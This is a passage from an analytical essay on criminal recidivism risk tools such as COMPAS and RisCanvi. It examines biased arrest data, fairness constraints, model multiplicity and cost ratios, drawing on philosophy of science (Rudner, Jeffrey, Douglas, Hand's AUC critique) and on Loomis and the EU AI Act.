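The white false positive rate is highest if COMPAS gave none of the hidden reoffenders a higher-risk label. All 349 recorded false positives would then be real, out of about 1,194 people who did not reoffend instead of 1,488. The rate would be 29 per cent, still well below the rate for Black defendants. The gaps in false positive and false negative rates cannot both shrink, because the first narrows only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23 per cent of the hidden reoffenders and the second only if it flagged more than 52 per cent. If it flagged a share between those figures, both gaps are wider than ProPublica reported.

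This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its error rates would match if the two groups reoffended equally often. If they did reoffend equally often and the records concealed it, the labels were more unequal than they looked. Northpointe's finding about predictive values is even more fragile. If the hidden white reoffenders had the same mix of labels as the recorded ones, about 63 of them, or 2.6 per cent of white defendants, would be enough to make flagged white defendants as likely to reoffend as flagged Black defendants. In Barenstein's corrected data, the figure would be nearly 4 per cent. The calculation shows how much hidden offending it would take to change the conclusions, but doesn't estimate how much there was.

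### Arrests for violence

Researchers often test risk tools against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion and victims provide a second source of information. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a US Bureau of Justice Statistics brief, compared national arrest figures with a survey that asked victims about their attackers. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault together, victims identified 35.9 per cent of offenders as Black, and Black people made up 36.1 per cent of those arrested. For white people, the shares were 43.8 and 38.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

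These are national shares based on what victims perceived, so they can't show that police in any one county arrest equally. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) analyzed police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
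|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For violent crimes known to the police, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89 per cent of simple assault offenders were Black, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 per cent of the offenders were Black, 54 per cent did. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may be less willing to help the police. When they used a regression to isolate the effect of an offender's race, the direction of the effect depended on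 which cases they included, so they drew no causal conclusion.

Florida was not among the 16 states. If it resembles them, Broward's arrest records miss more violence by Black defendants than by white ones, and some of the Black defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives on the violence scale did commit a violent offence. The false positive rate on that scale was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and a bias in arrests *against* Black offenders is unlikely to explain that gap. Such a bias could still have raised Black defendants' scores, because criminal history includes earlier drug arrests.

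The evidence on violence doesn't support the general recidivism score, which predicts any new misdemeanour or felony. It also shows that arrests can miss most crimes of a given type even when the racial gap is small, since only about a quarter of the rapes led to an arrest. A tool that predicts arrests will therefore badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders of any race, and most of its false negatives among them will count as correct predictions.

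### People whose outcomes nobody saw

Detention creates another gap in the records, because a person in jail has little opportunity to reoffend in the community. ProPublica tried to allow for this by requiring two years at liberty, but applied the rule only to people with no new offence. According to Barenstein, its two-year file kept 3,471 of the 3,473 people with any recorded reoffending, but only 3,743 of the 6,858 without. Many of the people left out were assessed too late to have two years at liberty, and some had spent too much of the period in jail or prison.

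The data therefore leave out high-scoring defendants whom the court locked up for most of those two years and who committed no new offence. Nobody can tell whether they would have reoffended if free. Those who would not have reoffended are false positives and suffered most from the error, but none of the counts include them.

The size of the distortion depends on why courts detain people. Suppose a tool flags 200 defendants, and a judge detains 100 of them after noticing signs of danger that the tool does not measure. Of those detained, 70 would have reoffended if released, and 40 of the 100 released do reoffend. The records of those released give a positive predictive value of 40 per cent, but the correct figure for all 200 is 55 per cent. If the judge had instead detained the 100 who could not afford bail, and they were no riskier than the rest, the figure from the records would be about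 right.

A comparison between races is misleading if judges' reasons for holding or releasing defendants differ by race. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can sometimes compare similar defendants who came before strict and lenient judges, since lenient judges release people whom strict ones would have held.

### A causal claim about race and COMPAS scores

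Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use the weakness of arrest data to dispute the idea that fairness reduces safety. If arrests exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants, they argue, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may predict violent crime just as well or better. The logic is sound, and the worked example above shows how this could happen. They support the argument in the case of COMPAS with two sets of results.

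Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first estimated the effect of race on the COMPAS score in three ways. One method gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their racial group, to make the groups comparable. Another pairs each Black defendant with a similar defendant of another race. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into similar sets and compares scores within each set. They report that Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, all else equal, and conclude that race causes higher scores.

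All three methods work only if the data include whatever else affects the score. The article lists criminal history among the characteristics it held equal, but the variables in its appendix do not include it. Those variables are sex, year of birth, marital status, language, legal and custody status, the agency, and details of the assessment. Northpointe bases the recidivism score mainly on criminal history, so a Black defendant with five prior arrests could have been matched with a white defendant who had none. ProPublica's much-criticised regression did include prior offences. The 12 to 19 per cent gap is therefore between people of similar age, sex and legal status, and the data don't show that race caused it.

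The results are also less precise than they look, because the 60,789 observations are not separate people. A third are scores for violence, a third for recidivism and a third for failure to appear, which implies about 20,000 assessments counted three times each. The variables also include the recommended level of supervision, which presumably depends on the score, so holding it equal would hide part of any real difference. The estimates are coefficients from 0.124 to 0.190, given without units. If they refer to the ten-point scale, the difference is less than a fifth of a point.

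Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also conclude that models like COMPAS make the bias in their data worse. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to reproduce the high and low COMPAS labels. A ratio comparing the two groups' labels, where 1 means equality, was 0.48 for the COMPAS labels and 0.38 for the model's predictions.

But the data in this experiment were scores COMPAS had already produced, and Northpointe built the tool from other records. The experiment shows that an imitation of COMPAS exaggerates the racial gap in COMPAS, which is a common effect of forcing a prediction into two classes. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another have a high score. If a model has no other information about them, its most accurate choice is to label everyone in the first group high and everyone in the second low. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they tested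 common models and not COMPAS itself, yet they infer that COMPAS probably adds at least as much bias.

### What the fairness constraints did

For their second set of results, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai searched for models that label an equal share of each racial group low risk. They then compared the labels with recorded reoffending for 1,244 people, a fifth of the corrected Broward file. Their tables use "positive" to mean a low-risk label, but the figures here are converted to the usual meaning, a high-risk label.

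| | Black, standard model | Black, constrained model | Others, standard model | Others, constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| False negatives | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| People flagged | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |

The constrained model produces similar results for both groups because it flags almost nobody. It missed 95 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended and 96 per cent of the other defendants who did. A county could achieve the same equality by not using the tool. A second version, which aimed at equal error rates, was less extreme. It cut false positives across both groups from 141 to 39 but raised false negatives from 151 to 261.

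Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these extra misses are only missed arrests. But hidden reoffending weakens that reply. If police overlook more offending by white defendants, a better forecast would flag more of them, whereas the constrained models flagged fewer people of every race. The reply would work if most of the extra misses were people arrested for something trivial or for nothing. ProPublica's data separate violent arrests from others, so researchers could check part of this, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue the point about violent crime without testing it. Their criticism is also partly mistaken, because the best-known estimate of how much equal error rates would reduce public safety already counted only violent arrests.

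### Equally accurate models in Catalonia

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue, on grounds that don't depend on arrests, that almost any prediction problem has several models that are about equally accurate, so an agency can choose one that treats groups more equally without losing accuracy. Two models that each mislabel 30 people in 100 may mislabel the same 30 or a different 30. If the errors don't overlap, the models label 60 people differently, and those people's labels depend on which model the agency picks.

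In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters for RisCanvi, a tool that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess inmates since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a person, 23 of which can change during a sentence, and its risk levels inform decisions on parole and prison conditions.

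They measured reoffending by return to prison rather than by arrest. With researchers at the Catalan justice department, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into a set of rules and applied them to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. A reoffender is someone who returns to prison within five years for a crime committed after release. This definition excludes many unfounded arrests, but it also misses more offenders than arrest data would, because some new crimes don't lead back to prison.

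Singh and Castillo first used an optimisation program to find an accurate point scale with whole-number weights. They required that signs of progress could never raise a person's score. They then looked for other point scales whose error on past cases was at most one percentage point higher, and kept those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They repeated this from ten starting points and obtained 78 models.

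The models weighted the same facts quite differently but usually labelled people the same way. Two models picked at random agreed on an average person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the people released in 2019. They disagreed mainly on people close to the cut-off.

This was much better than the worst case, which Singh and Castillo calculated exactly. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about someone, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person, so total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. For 78 models that are each wrong 35 per cent of the time, roughly the error rate of their first point scale, average agreement could have been as low as 54 per cent.

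Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk level when the 78 models assign a person different ones, citing the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Someone gets a higher-risk label only if every model assigns it. The table gives the results for the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent reoffended. CatBoost is a more complex model that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi.

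| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 63.6% | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Single point scale | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest risk of 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

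CatBoost and the single point scale are the best evidence that the choice of model matters. They were about equally accurate, but the largest gap in false positive rates was 11 points for CatBoost and under 3 for the single point scale. The further search for fairer models added little in that year, since the single point scale already had small gaps. The search found a policy with a gap of half a point, but that may not last, because the same policy had a gap of 14 points on the cases used to build the models.

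The lowest-risk policy has a false negative rate of 31 per cent, nearly double the single scale's 17 per cent. For every 1,000 people released, it produces about 108 fewer false positives and 41 more false negatives. That is an improvement if a false negative is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. Singh and Castillo accept that the policy reduces public safety, but note that RisCanvi as used misses far more reoffenders.

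Part of the policy's success comes from how Singh and Castillo built the models. People released between 2015 and 2018 entered the training data only if they had reoffended, because nobody could yet be sure about the others. ProPublica made a similar selection by mistake, but Singh and Castillo did it deliberately, and their models were less accurate without it. As a result, more than half of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29 per cent of the people released in 2019, which would tend to make the scores too high. Taking the lowest of 78 scores offsets some of that. A demanding test of the policy would compare it with a single model whose cut-off had been raised until it also missed 31 per cent of reoffenders.

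Choosing a different model does not remove the effect of different base rates. Over the ten years, 50 per cent of people under 30 reoffended, as did 36 per cent of older people. If both groups had the error rates of the lowest-risk policy, 71 per cent of younger people labelled higher-risk would reoffend, compared with 58 per cent of older people with the same label.

### When both errors can fall

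A new model is better at any cost ratio R if it reduces either false positives or false negatives without increasing the other. If one rises while the other falls, the new model is better only for some values of R. The next table applies this test to the comparisons in the two studies, with changes in errors per 1,000 people.

| Change | False positives | False negatives | Better if R is |
|---|---|---|---|
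| Broward: standard model to equal shares labelled low risk | −70 | +153 | below 0.5 |
| Broward: standard model to the version aimed at equal error rates | −82 | +88 | below 0.9 |
| Catalonia: CatBoost to the single point scale | −26 | +14 | below 1.8 |
| Catalonia: single point scale to the lowest-risk policy | −108 | +41 | below 2.6 |
| Catalonia: RisCanvi to the lowest-risk policy | +160 | −154 | above 1.0 |

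None of these changes reduces both kinds of error. The first four reduce false positives but increase false negatives, as raising a cut-off does, and the last does the reverse. RisCanvi and the lowest-risk policy are almost equally accurate overall, so anyone who prefers the lowest-risk policy must think a missed reoffender is at least as bad as a wrongful label. Singh and Castillo judged their models mainly by balanced accuracy, which gives the two error rates equal weight. With a base rate of 29 per cent, this treats a miss as about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful label.

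A new model can reduce both false positives and false negatives if the existing tool uses its data poorly or lacks useful data, such as an up-to-date record of a person's treatment. An agency can test this by setting the new model's cut-off so that its false positive rate matches the old tool's, then checking whether it misses fewer reoffenders. If it does, the agency can adjust the cut-off to divide the improvement between the two errors as it likes. Comparing two models at the cut-offs their designers chose can't show whether one forecasts better or is only more lenient or stricter.

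This test still relies on recorded outcomes, so a change that fails it may actually make the model better at predicting offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite an example from Michael Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, in which two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood predicts arrests better and offences worse. Leaving it out could therefore reduce both false positives and false negatives when measured against actual offences, but increase both when measured against arrests. An agency that checked only arrest records would then reject the better model.

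## Whether fairness measures contain value judgements, and who should make them

An agency that compares models by how well they predict arrests has chosen arrests as the outcome to predict, and its cut-off will favour one kind of error over the other. Some philosophers of science conclude from choices like these that nobody can build or use a risk tool without judging how bad its mistakes would be. Others reply that statisticians can estimate the risk and leave that judgement to someone else.

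For criminal risk scores, the argument that values are unavoidable comes down to four claims:

1. An official who acts on a score needs a cut-off.
2. Each cut-off is reasonable only for a certain range of cost ratios.
3. A cost ratio is a judgement of value, because no data can show how many wrongful flags are as bad as one missed reoffender.
4. Requiring a measure such as the false positive rate to be equal across groups restricts the cost ratios that an agency can apply to each group.

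If all four are true, people who disagree about fairness measures are at least partly disagreeing about the costs of errors.

### Drugs, belt buckles and defendants

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a factory inspector should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

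The threshold rule, under which an agency flags anyone whose chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + R), is a numerical version of the same point. The match is not exact, because Rudner was writing about what scientists accept as true, whereas a judge can order supervision for someone with a 30 per cent chance of reoffending without believing that this person will reoffend. Rudner's argument is therefore easier to apply to courts than to laboratories, since a judge plainly has to choose an action.

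A county could avoid a single cut-off by increasing supervision gradually as scores rise, but each increase would have its own cut-off. A cut-off implies a cost ratio even if it came from a vendor's default settings and nobody in the county had a ratio in mind. Facts such as how often people lose their jobs after a month in jail matter to the ratio, but they can't show how many lost jobs are as bad as one burglary.

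Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument from the final verdict on a hypothesis to earlier stages of research. Its main examples are studies of whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some unexposed animals also develop cancer, so researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Researchers risk similar errors when they classify doubtful data or rely on a background assumption, and policymakers may never hear about those choices.

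Douglas does not think values can serve as evidence. Wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Similarly, believing that assault is a terrible crime is no reason to raise one's estimate of a defendant's risk, but it is a reason to act at a lower level of estimated risk.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this work to risk tools and argues that machine-learning systems are value laden in much the same way as human decisions, because their designers must make trade-offs, some of which affect certain groups more than others.

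### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts or rejects hypotheses has to make value judgements, and concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor who plans to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who plans to inoculate monkeys. If the laboratory simply accepts or rejects the batch, its verdict may be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less dangerous use. Jeffrey would have the scientist give both of them the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

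A good argument against fixed risk labels is that the same person may need different treatment at different stages of a case. Suppose a defendant has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending. If a county considers a missed reoffender three times as bad as an unnecessary telephone call, its threshold for a call is 25 per cent, so it should arrange one. The same county might consider a wrongful detention twice as bad as a missed reoffender. Its threshold for detention would then be 67 per cent, so it should let the defendant go home. A "higher risk" label would fit the decision about the call but not the one about detention.

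Northpointe's defence of COMPAS similarly depended on the view that a tool's accuracy can be judged without considering the costs of its errors. The company's 2016 report presented predictive values and the AUC as findings about accuracy, and mentioned those costs only in an appendix.

Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 40 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40 per cent, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but counted Rudner's argument among the most serious difficulties for the proposal. Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list laws without giving the probability that they are true.

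MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, offers a more practical defence. An analyst can include doubt about a probability in the probability itself. If the analyst thinks a defendant's chance of reoffending is equally likely to be 30 or 50 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent for a single decision. The analyst can also report how much more data might change that figure. For Douglas's earlier stages, MacGillivray recommends that analysts try several models and assumptions, report how much the answers vary, and leave the values to a separate, explicit decision analysis.

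### What a probability leaves undecided

Contrary to Jeffrey's advice, COMPAS gives a rank and a label rather than a probability. The same label can therefore mean very different risks on different scales. In Broward, 31 per cent of people labelled low risk for general recidivism had a new arrest within two years. On the violence scale, only 14 per cent of people in one racial group who had the top score of 10 were later arrested for a violent offence. So a "high" risk of violence could mean less than half the chance that a "low" risk of any offence did. A judge might reasonably worry more about the 14 per cent risk of violence, but only because violence is worse, and the label does not separate the likelihood of an offence from its severity.

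Designers could avoid most of these value judgements by reporting risk as a percentage. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion that scientists make value judgements, but her defence depends partly on the form in which they have to report their results. A designer who may use only "low", "medium" and "high" has to decide whether a 40 per cent risk is low or medium. If the agency will accept "40 per cent", the judge has to make that decision instead.

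Even a percentage has to be the chance of a particular outcome, such as any new arrest, a violent arrest or a return to prison. Someone who often shoplifts could rank near the top for any new arrest and near the bottom for a violent one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call such decisions about what to predict implicit normative choices. But these choices are a weak objection to Jeffrey, because most defenders of neutral science already accept that they depend on values. MacGillivray assumes that deciding which risks to study depends on values, and claims neutrality only for the analysis of the evidence. Rudner also thought it a poor argument to point out that scientists choose their problems.

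Deciding which records count as reoffending is harder to keep neutral. Courts in Catalonia can be so slow that someone finishes one prison sentence and then returns to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began. Singh and Castillo wrote rules to exclude such cases, had specialists in sentence enforcement check samples of the results, and revised the rules until the results fully matched the specialists' judgements. Counting an ambiguous record as reoffending risks making similar people look too dangerous, while not counting it risks making them look too safe. Douglas had this kind of decision about data in mind.

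MacGillivray would code the doubtful records both ways and report both results. That works well when there are only a few doubts. But three ways of coding the records, two follow-up periods and the 78 models that Singh and Castillo found would produce 468 forecasts for each person, and somebody has to decide which ones a judge will see. Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy is one way to decide, but it rests on a legal principle rather than a claim about accuracy.

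### Costs in the training loss

A designer also needs a loss function, the formula that sets how heavily each mistake counts when software fits a model to past cases. Singh and Castillo used a balanced loss, which gives the two error rates equal weight, as does the balanced accuracy by which they judged their models. The implied cost ratio of a false negative to a false positive is therefore the number of non-reoffenders for each reoffender.

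That ratio changes with the population's reoffending rate, even if the harm of a crime or of a longer sentence stays the same. Over the ten years of data, 39 per cent of people released from Catalan prisons reoffended, so a missed reoffender counts as 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful label, compared with 2.4 times among people released in 2019. For women, 47 per cent of whom reoffended over the ten years, a balanced loss used on its own would imply a ratio of only 1.1.

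Jeffrey's defenders can reasonably reply that a designer can train a model to estimate probabilities, as Elkan recommended, and leave the cost ratio until later. Some loss functions, such as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, are lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, whatever the costs of errors. With enough data and a flexible enough model, all such functions lead to the same forecasts. When the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, the forecasts depend on which function the designer chooses, because each gives more weight to errors in some parts of the risk scale than in others. A designer who knows that a county will detain people only above 60 per cent has reason to care most about errors near 60 per cent. So the training loss need not contain a judgement about costs, but a designer who ignores how an agency will use the forecasts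 may make them least accurate near the agency's threshold.

### Hand's argument about the AUC

The AUC seems to be the best example of an accuracy measure that doesn't weigh false positives against false negatives, because calculating it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of reoffenders flagged against the share of non-reoffenders flagged at every possible cut-off. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the company argued that the similar curves for Black and white defendants disproved the finding of bias.

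In 2009 the statistician David Hand argued that the AUC contains hidden cost weights that differ from one tool to the next. In an invented example, two tools each assess the same 200 people, of whom 100 reoffend, and give each person one of two labels. The unit of cost is one wrongful flag.

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
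| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total cost of errors if R = 1/3 | 27 | 53 |
| Total cost of errors if R = 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Total cost of errors if R = 3 | 160 | 80 |

X and Y have equal AUCs, but X is better for an agency that most wants to avoid wrongful flags, and Y is better for one that most wants to avoid missing reoffenders.

Hand showed that the AUC reflects an average loss over different cost ratios. An agency that doesn't know its cost ratio could draw one at random and use the best cut-off for that ratio. If the two costs always add up to the same amount, there is a way of drawing the ratio that makes the agency's average loss proportional to 1 minus the AUC. But this way of drawing the ratio depends on the tool's own scores. Each group of people with the same score contributes the ratio at which flagging them would just break even, in proportion to the group's size.

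Tool X flags 60 people, 50 of whom reoffend, so flagging them breaks even at a cost ratio of 10/50, or 0.2. Of the 140 it does not flag, 50 reoffend, so flagging them would break even at 90/50, or 1.8. Its AUC therefore puts 30 per cent of the weight on a ratio of 0.2 and 70 per cent on 1.8. The same calculation for Y puts 70 per cent on 0.56 and 30 per cent on 5. An agency that compares the two AUCs as if they measured losses is therefore judging X and Y by different opinions about crime and detention. Hand proposed using one stated distribution of cost ratios for every tool instead.

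The AUC still measures how well a score ranks people, however harmful the errors are. Northpointe could report an AUC of 0.69 for each racial group without taking a view on the harm of detention. The harm of errors matters when someone chooses a tool because its AUC is higher, or treats equal AUCs as proof that two groups suffer equally from errors. Black and white defendants have different score distributions, so even the two values of 0.69 weight the cost ratios differently.

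### Whether the measures themselves encode costs

An error rate is only a proportion. The false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward is 45 per cent whether the reader thinks a wrongful label is trivial or disastrous. Values become relevant when someone requires the rates to be equal. Some critics therefore go too far when they treat each fairness measure as a judgement about how much harm errors do.

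The effect of such a requirement depends on the measure. Requiring calibration doesn't restrict the cost ratio, because the scores stay calibrated wherever a county puts its cut-off.

Equal error rates restrict the cost ratio, because the separate cut-offs that would bring Broward's rates close together imply a lower ratio for Black defendants. Exact predictive parity would also need separate cut-offs, but in the opposite direction, because flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white ones. To close that gap by moving a cut-off, the county would have to flag Black defendants at lower scores or white defendants only at higher ones. Either change would treat missing a Black reoffender as a worse error than missing a white one. Northpointe accepted a rough match, so it never suggested either change.

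The claim that fairness measures restrict cost ratios is true of error rate balance and predictive parity, but not of calibration. These two measures constrain the groups' cost ratios jointly without determining either one. For example, two groups can have equal false positive rates of 5 per cent or of 45 per cent, so a county that has promised equality still has to choose what the shared rate should be.

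| Measure | What it compares between groups | What it ignores | Cost judgement its use requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Reoffending among people with the same score | How many people in each group have high scores | None until someone sets a cut-off |
| Predictive parity | Reoffending among people labelled higher risk | Reoffenders labelled low risk | A cut-off, and often a separate cost ratio for each group if the match must be exact |
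| Equal false positive rates | Labels of people who did not reoffend | Missed reoffenders | A cut-off, and usually a separate cost ratio for each group |
| Equal false negative rates | Labels of people who reoffended | Wrongly flagged people | A cut-off, and usually a separate cost ratio for each group |
| Equal AUC | How well scores rank people within each group | Differences in average score between groups | None for ranking, but hidden weights if used to compare losses |
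| Equal accuracy | Share of labels that matched the outcome | Which kind of error occurred | A cut-off, and treating both errors as equally bad |
| Equal average cost of errors | Errors per person, weighted by R | Who within each group bears the errors | A stated cost ratio |

The entries about separate cost ratios describe what a policy implies, but its supporters may not think in those terms. Someone who wants equal false positive rates need not believe that jailing a Black defendant by mistake is worse than jailing a white one by mistake. They may think that a court owes people who will not reoffend an equal chance of going free, even if this makes the public somewhat less safe. Similarly, people support giving every adult one vote without believing that all voters are equally wise.

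ProPublica and Northpointe also disagreed about whose point of view a fairness measure should take, and agreeing on how bad each kind of error is would not settle that. Two county officials might both think a missed reoffender is 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful flag, and therefore both choose a cut-off of 5. One could still side with ProPublica out of concern for people who will not reoffend, and the other with Northpointe because a judge can't yet know who those people are.

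Choosing between those positions is also a value judgement, but one about whom the court must be able to justify itself to. Hellman's distinction between what a judge should believe and how a court should treat people describes the disagreement better than any value of R. Chouldechova makes the related point that a tool free of predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where an agency uses it. Northpointe could therefore be right about the score, and ProPublica could still be right to object to its effects on people.

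### Who sets the cut-offs now

The COMPAS vendor made the first choice when it divided the ten scores into low, medium and high. The Broward sheriff's office added its own cutoffs at scores of 6 and 8. Judges could ignore both, but they received the vendor's labels before making any decision themselves.

The foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid for the development of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool with a six-point scale for failure to appear in court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. The designers set the threshold for the flag at 4 out of a possible 7 points. A current violent charge counts for 2 points, being 20 or younger with such a charge adds 1, and having another charge pending adds 1. A 20-year-old with both charges and no convictions therefore gets the flag, while a 21-year-old with the same record has 3 points and does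 not.

In each jurisdiction, local courts and their partners draw up a table that matches every combination of the two scaled scores to a set of release conditions. One county can require monthly meetings for the same scores that carry no conditions in a neighbouring county. This follows Jeffrey's advice fairly closely, since the designers supply the score and local officials choose the response. But the table doesn't specify a cost ratio, and officials can complete it without discussing how many unnecessary meetings they would accept to prevent one crime.

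Congress chose the risk labels and their consequences for federal prisoners but left the scoring to the Justice Department. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Attorney General to create a system that classifies every prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. The department's tool is called PATTERN. Prisoners can earn time credits for taking part in approved programmes, but they generally need a minimum or low classification to use the credits to leave prison early. A warden can approve exceptions.

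Where the line between low and medium falls can therefore affect whether someone spends extra months in prison. The Act doesn't define "low" as any particular chance of reoffending. When the department revised the tool in 2022, it moved the boundaries, which changed who could qualify for early release without a new vote in Congress. Philadelphia's probation leaders are still unusual in having put a number on the trade-off, beginning with a ratio of 10.

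### What Loomis and the EU AI Act require

Biddle's paper examines *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting, and the report prepared for the sentencing judge included high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that relying on a secret formula violated his right to due process. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. A judge who considers a score must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

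The court required a written warning in any report that contained COMPAS scores. The warning had to state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular individuals, and that studies have raised questions about whether the tool classifies too many minority offenders as higher risk. It also had to state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

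None of this requires an error rate, let alone a cost ratio. A judge learns that the tool may be wrong more often about some groups, but not how often, or which type of error the cut-off makes more likely. Requiring judges to give independent reasons limits the damage from a badly placed cut-off, but doesn't help them decide how much weight to give a score of 8.

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. As Singh and Castillo note, the Act classifies tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk and allows them under conditions.

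The Act originally applied the conditions for these tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original text gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, which matters for a tool as old as RisCanvi.

Under the Act's conditions, a provider must check its data for bias, allow for human oversight, and state the tool's accuracy in the instructions. Public bodies must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a tool. The Act comes closest to a cost ratio in its rules on technical documentation, under which the provider must record what it designed the system to optimise and explain the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. A regulator who read that Singh and Castillo's models minimise a balanced loss could work out the implied ratio.

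But the Act does not require anyone to state or defend the ratio, and a provider could report accuracy as an AUC, which uses the weights that Hand objected to. The duties also fall mainly on the provider, although a prison service or police force may set the cut-off. The rights assessment covers harm to the people the tool assesses, and the agency can complete it without comparing that harm with the harm of missed offences.

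### Legislators, judges or designers

Legislators have the clearest authority to decide how much wrongful detention the public is willing to accept for a given reduction in crime. They answer to voters, who include future victims as well as people whom a court might jail by mistake. MacGillivray asks what authority scientists would have to make such judgements, since they have no special expertise in moral reasoning and don't represent the wider society. Hamilton mentions that more than 100 civil rights groups, legal organisations and government watchdogs signed a joint statement of concern about risk tools. If the accepted ratio of wrongful detention to crime reduction were published, such groups could argue that the number was wrong.

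However, a legislature can't set one ratio for every case, because the ratio depends on the predicted offence and the consequence of a flag. It could set a range for each consequence. If the range for supervision were 1 to 3, the agency would have to supervise anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of reoffending, could not supervise anyone below 25 per cent, and could decide for itself in between. Politicians may prefer a law that uses a word like "low", because an opponent could quote a ratio after a notorious crime as the number of victims they had been willing to accept.

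Jeffrey's proposal seems to favour judges, since it leaves values to whoever takes the decision. Judges can also learn things about a defendant that no statute could list, such as a sick parent at home or a threat against a particular witness. But judges can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose one judge has a cost ratio of 3 for detention, which gives a threshold of 25 per cent, and another in the same courthouse has a ratio of 0.5, which gives a threshold of 67 per cent. The first would detain a defendant with a 40 per cent chance of reoffending, and the second would release the same defendant. Unless the judges state their ratios, the defendant's lawyer can't show that the difference comes from the judge and not from the facts of the case.

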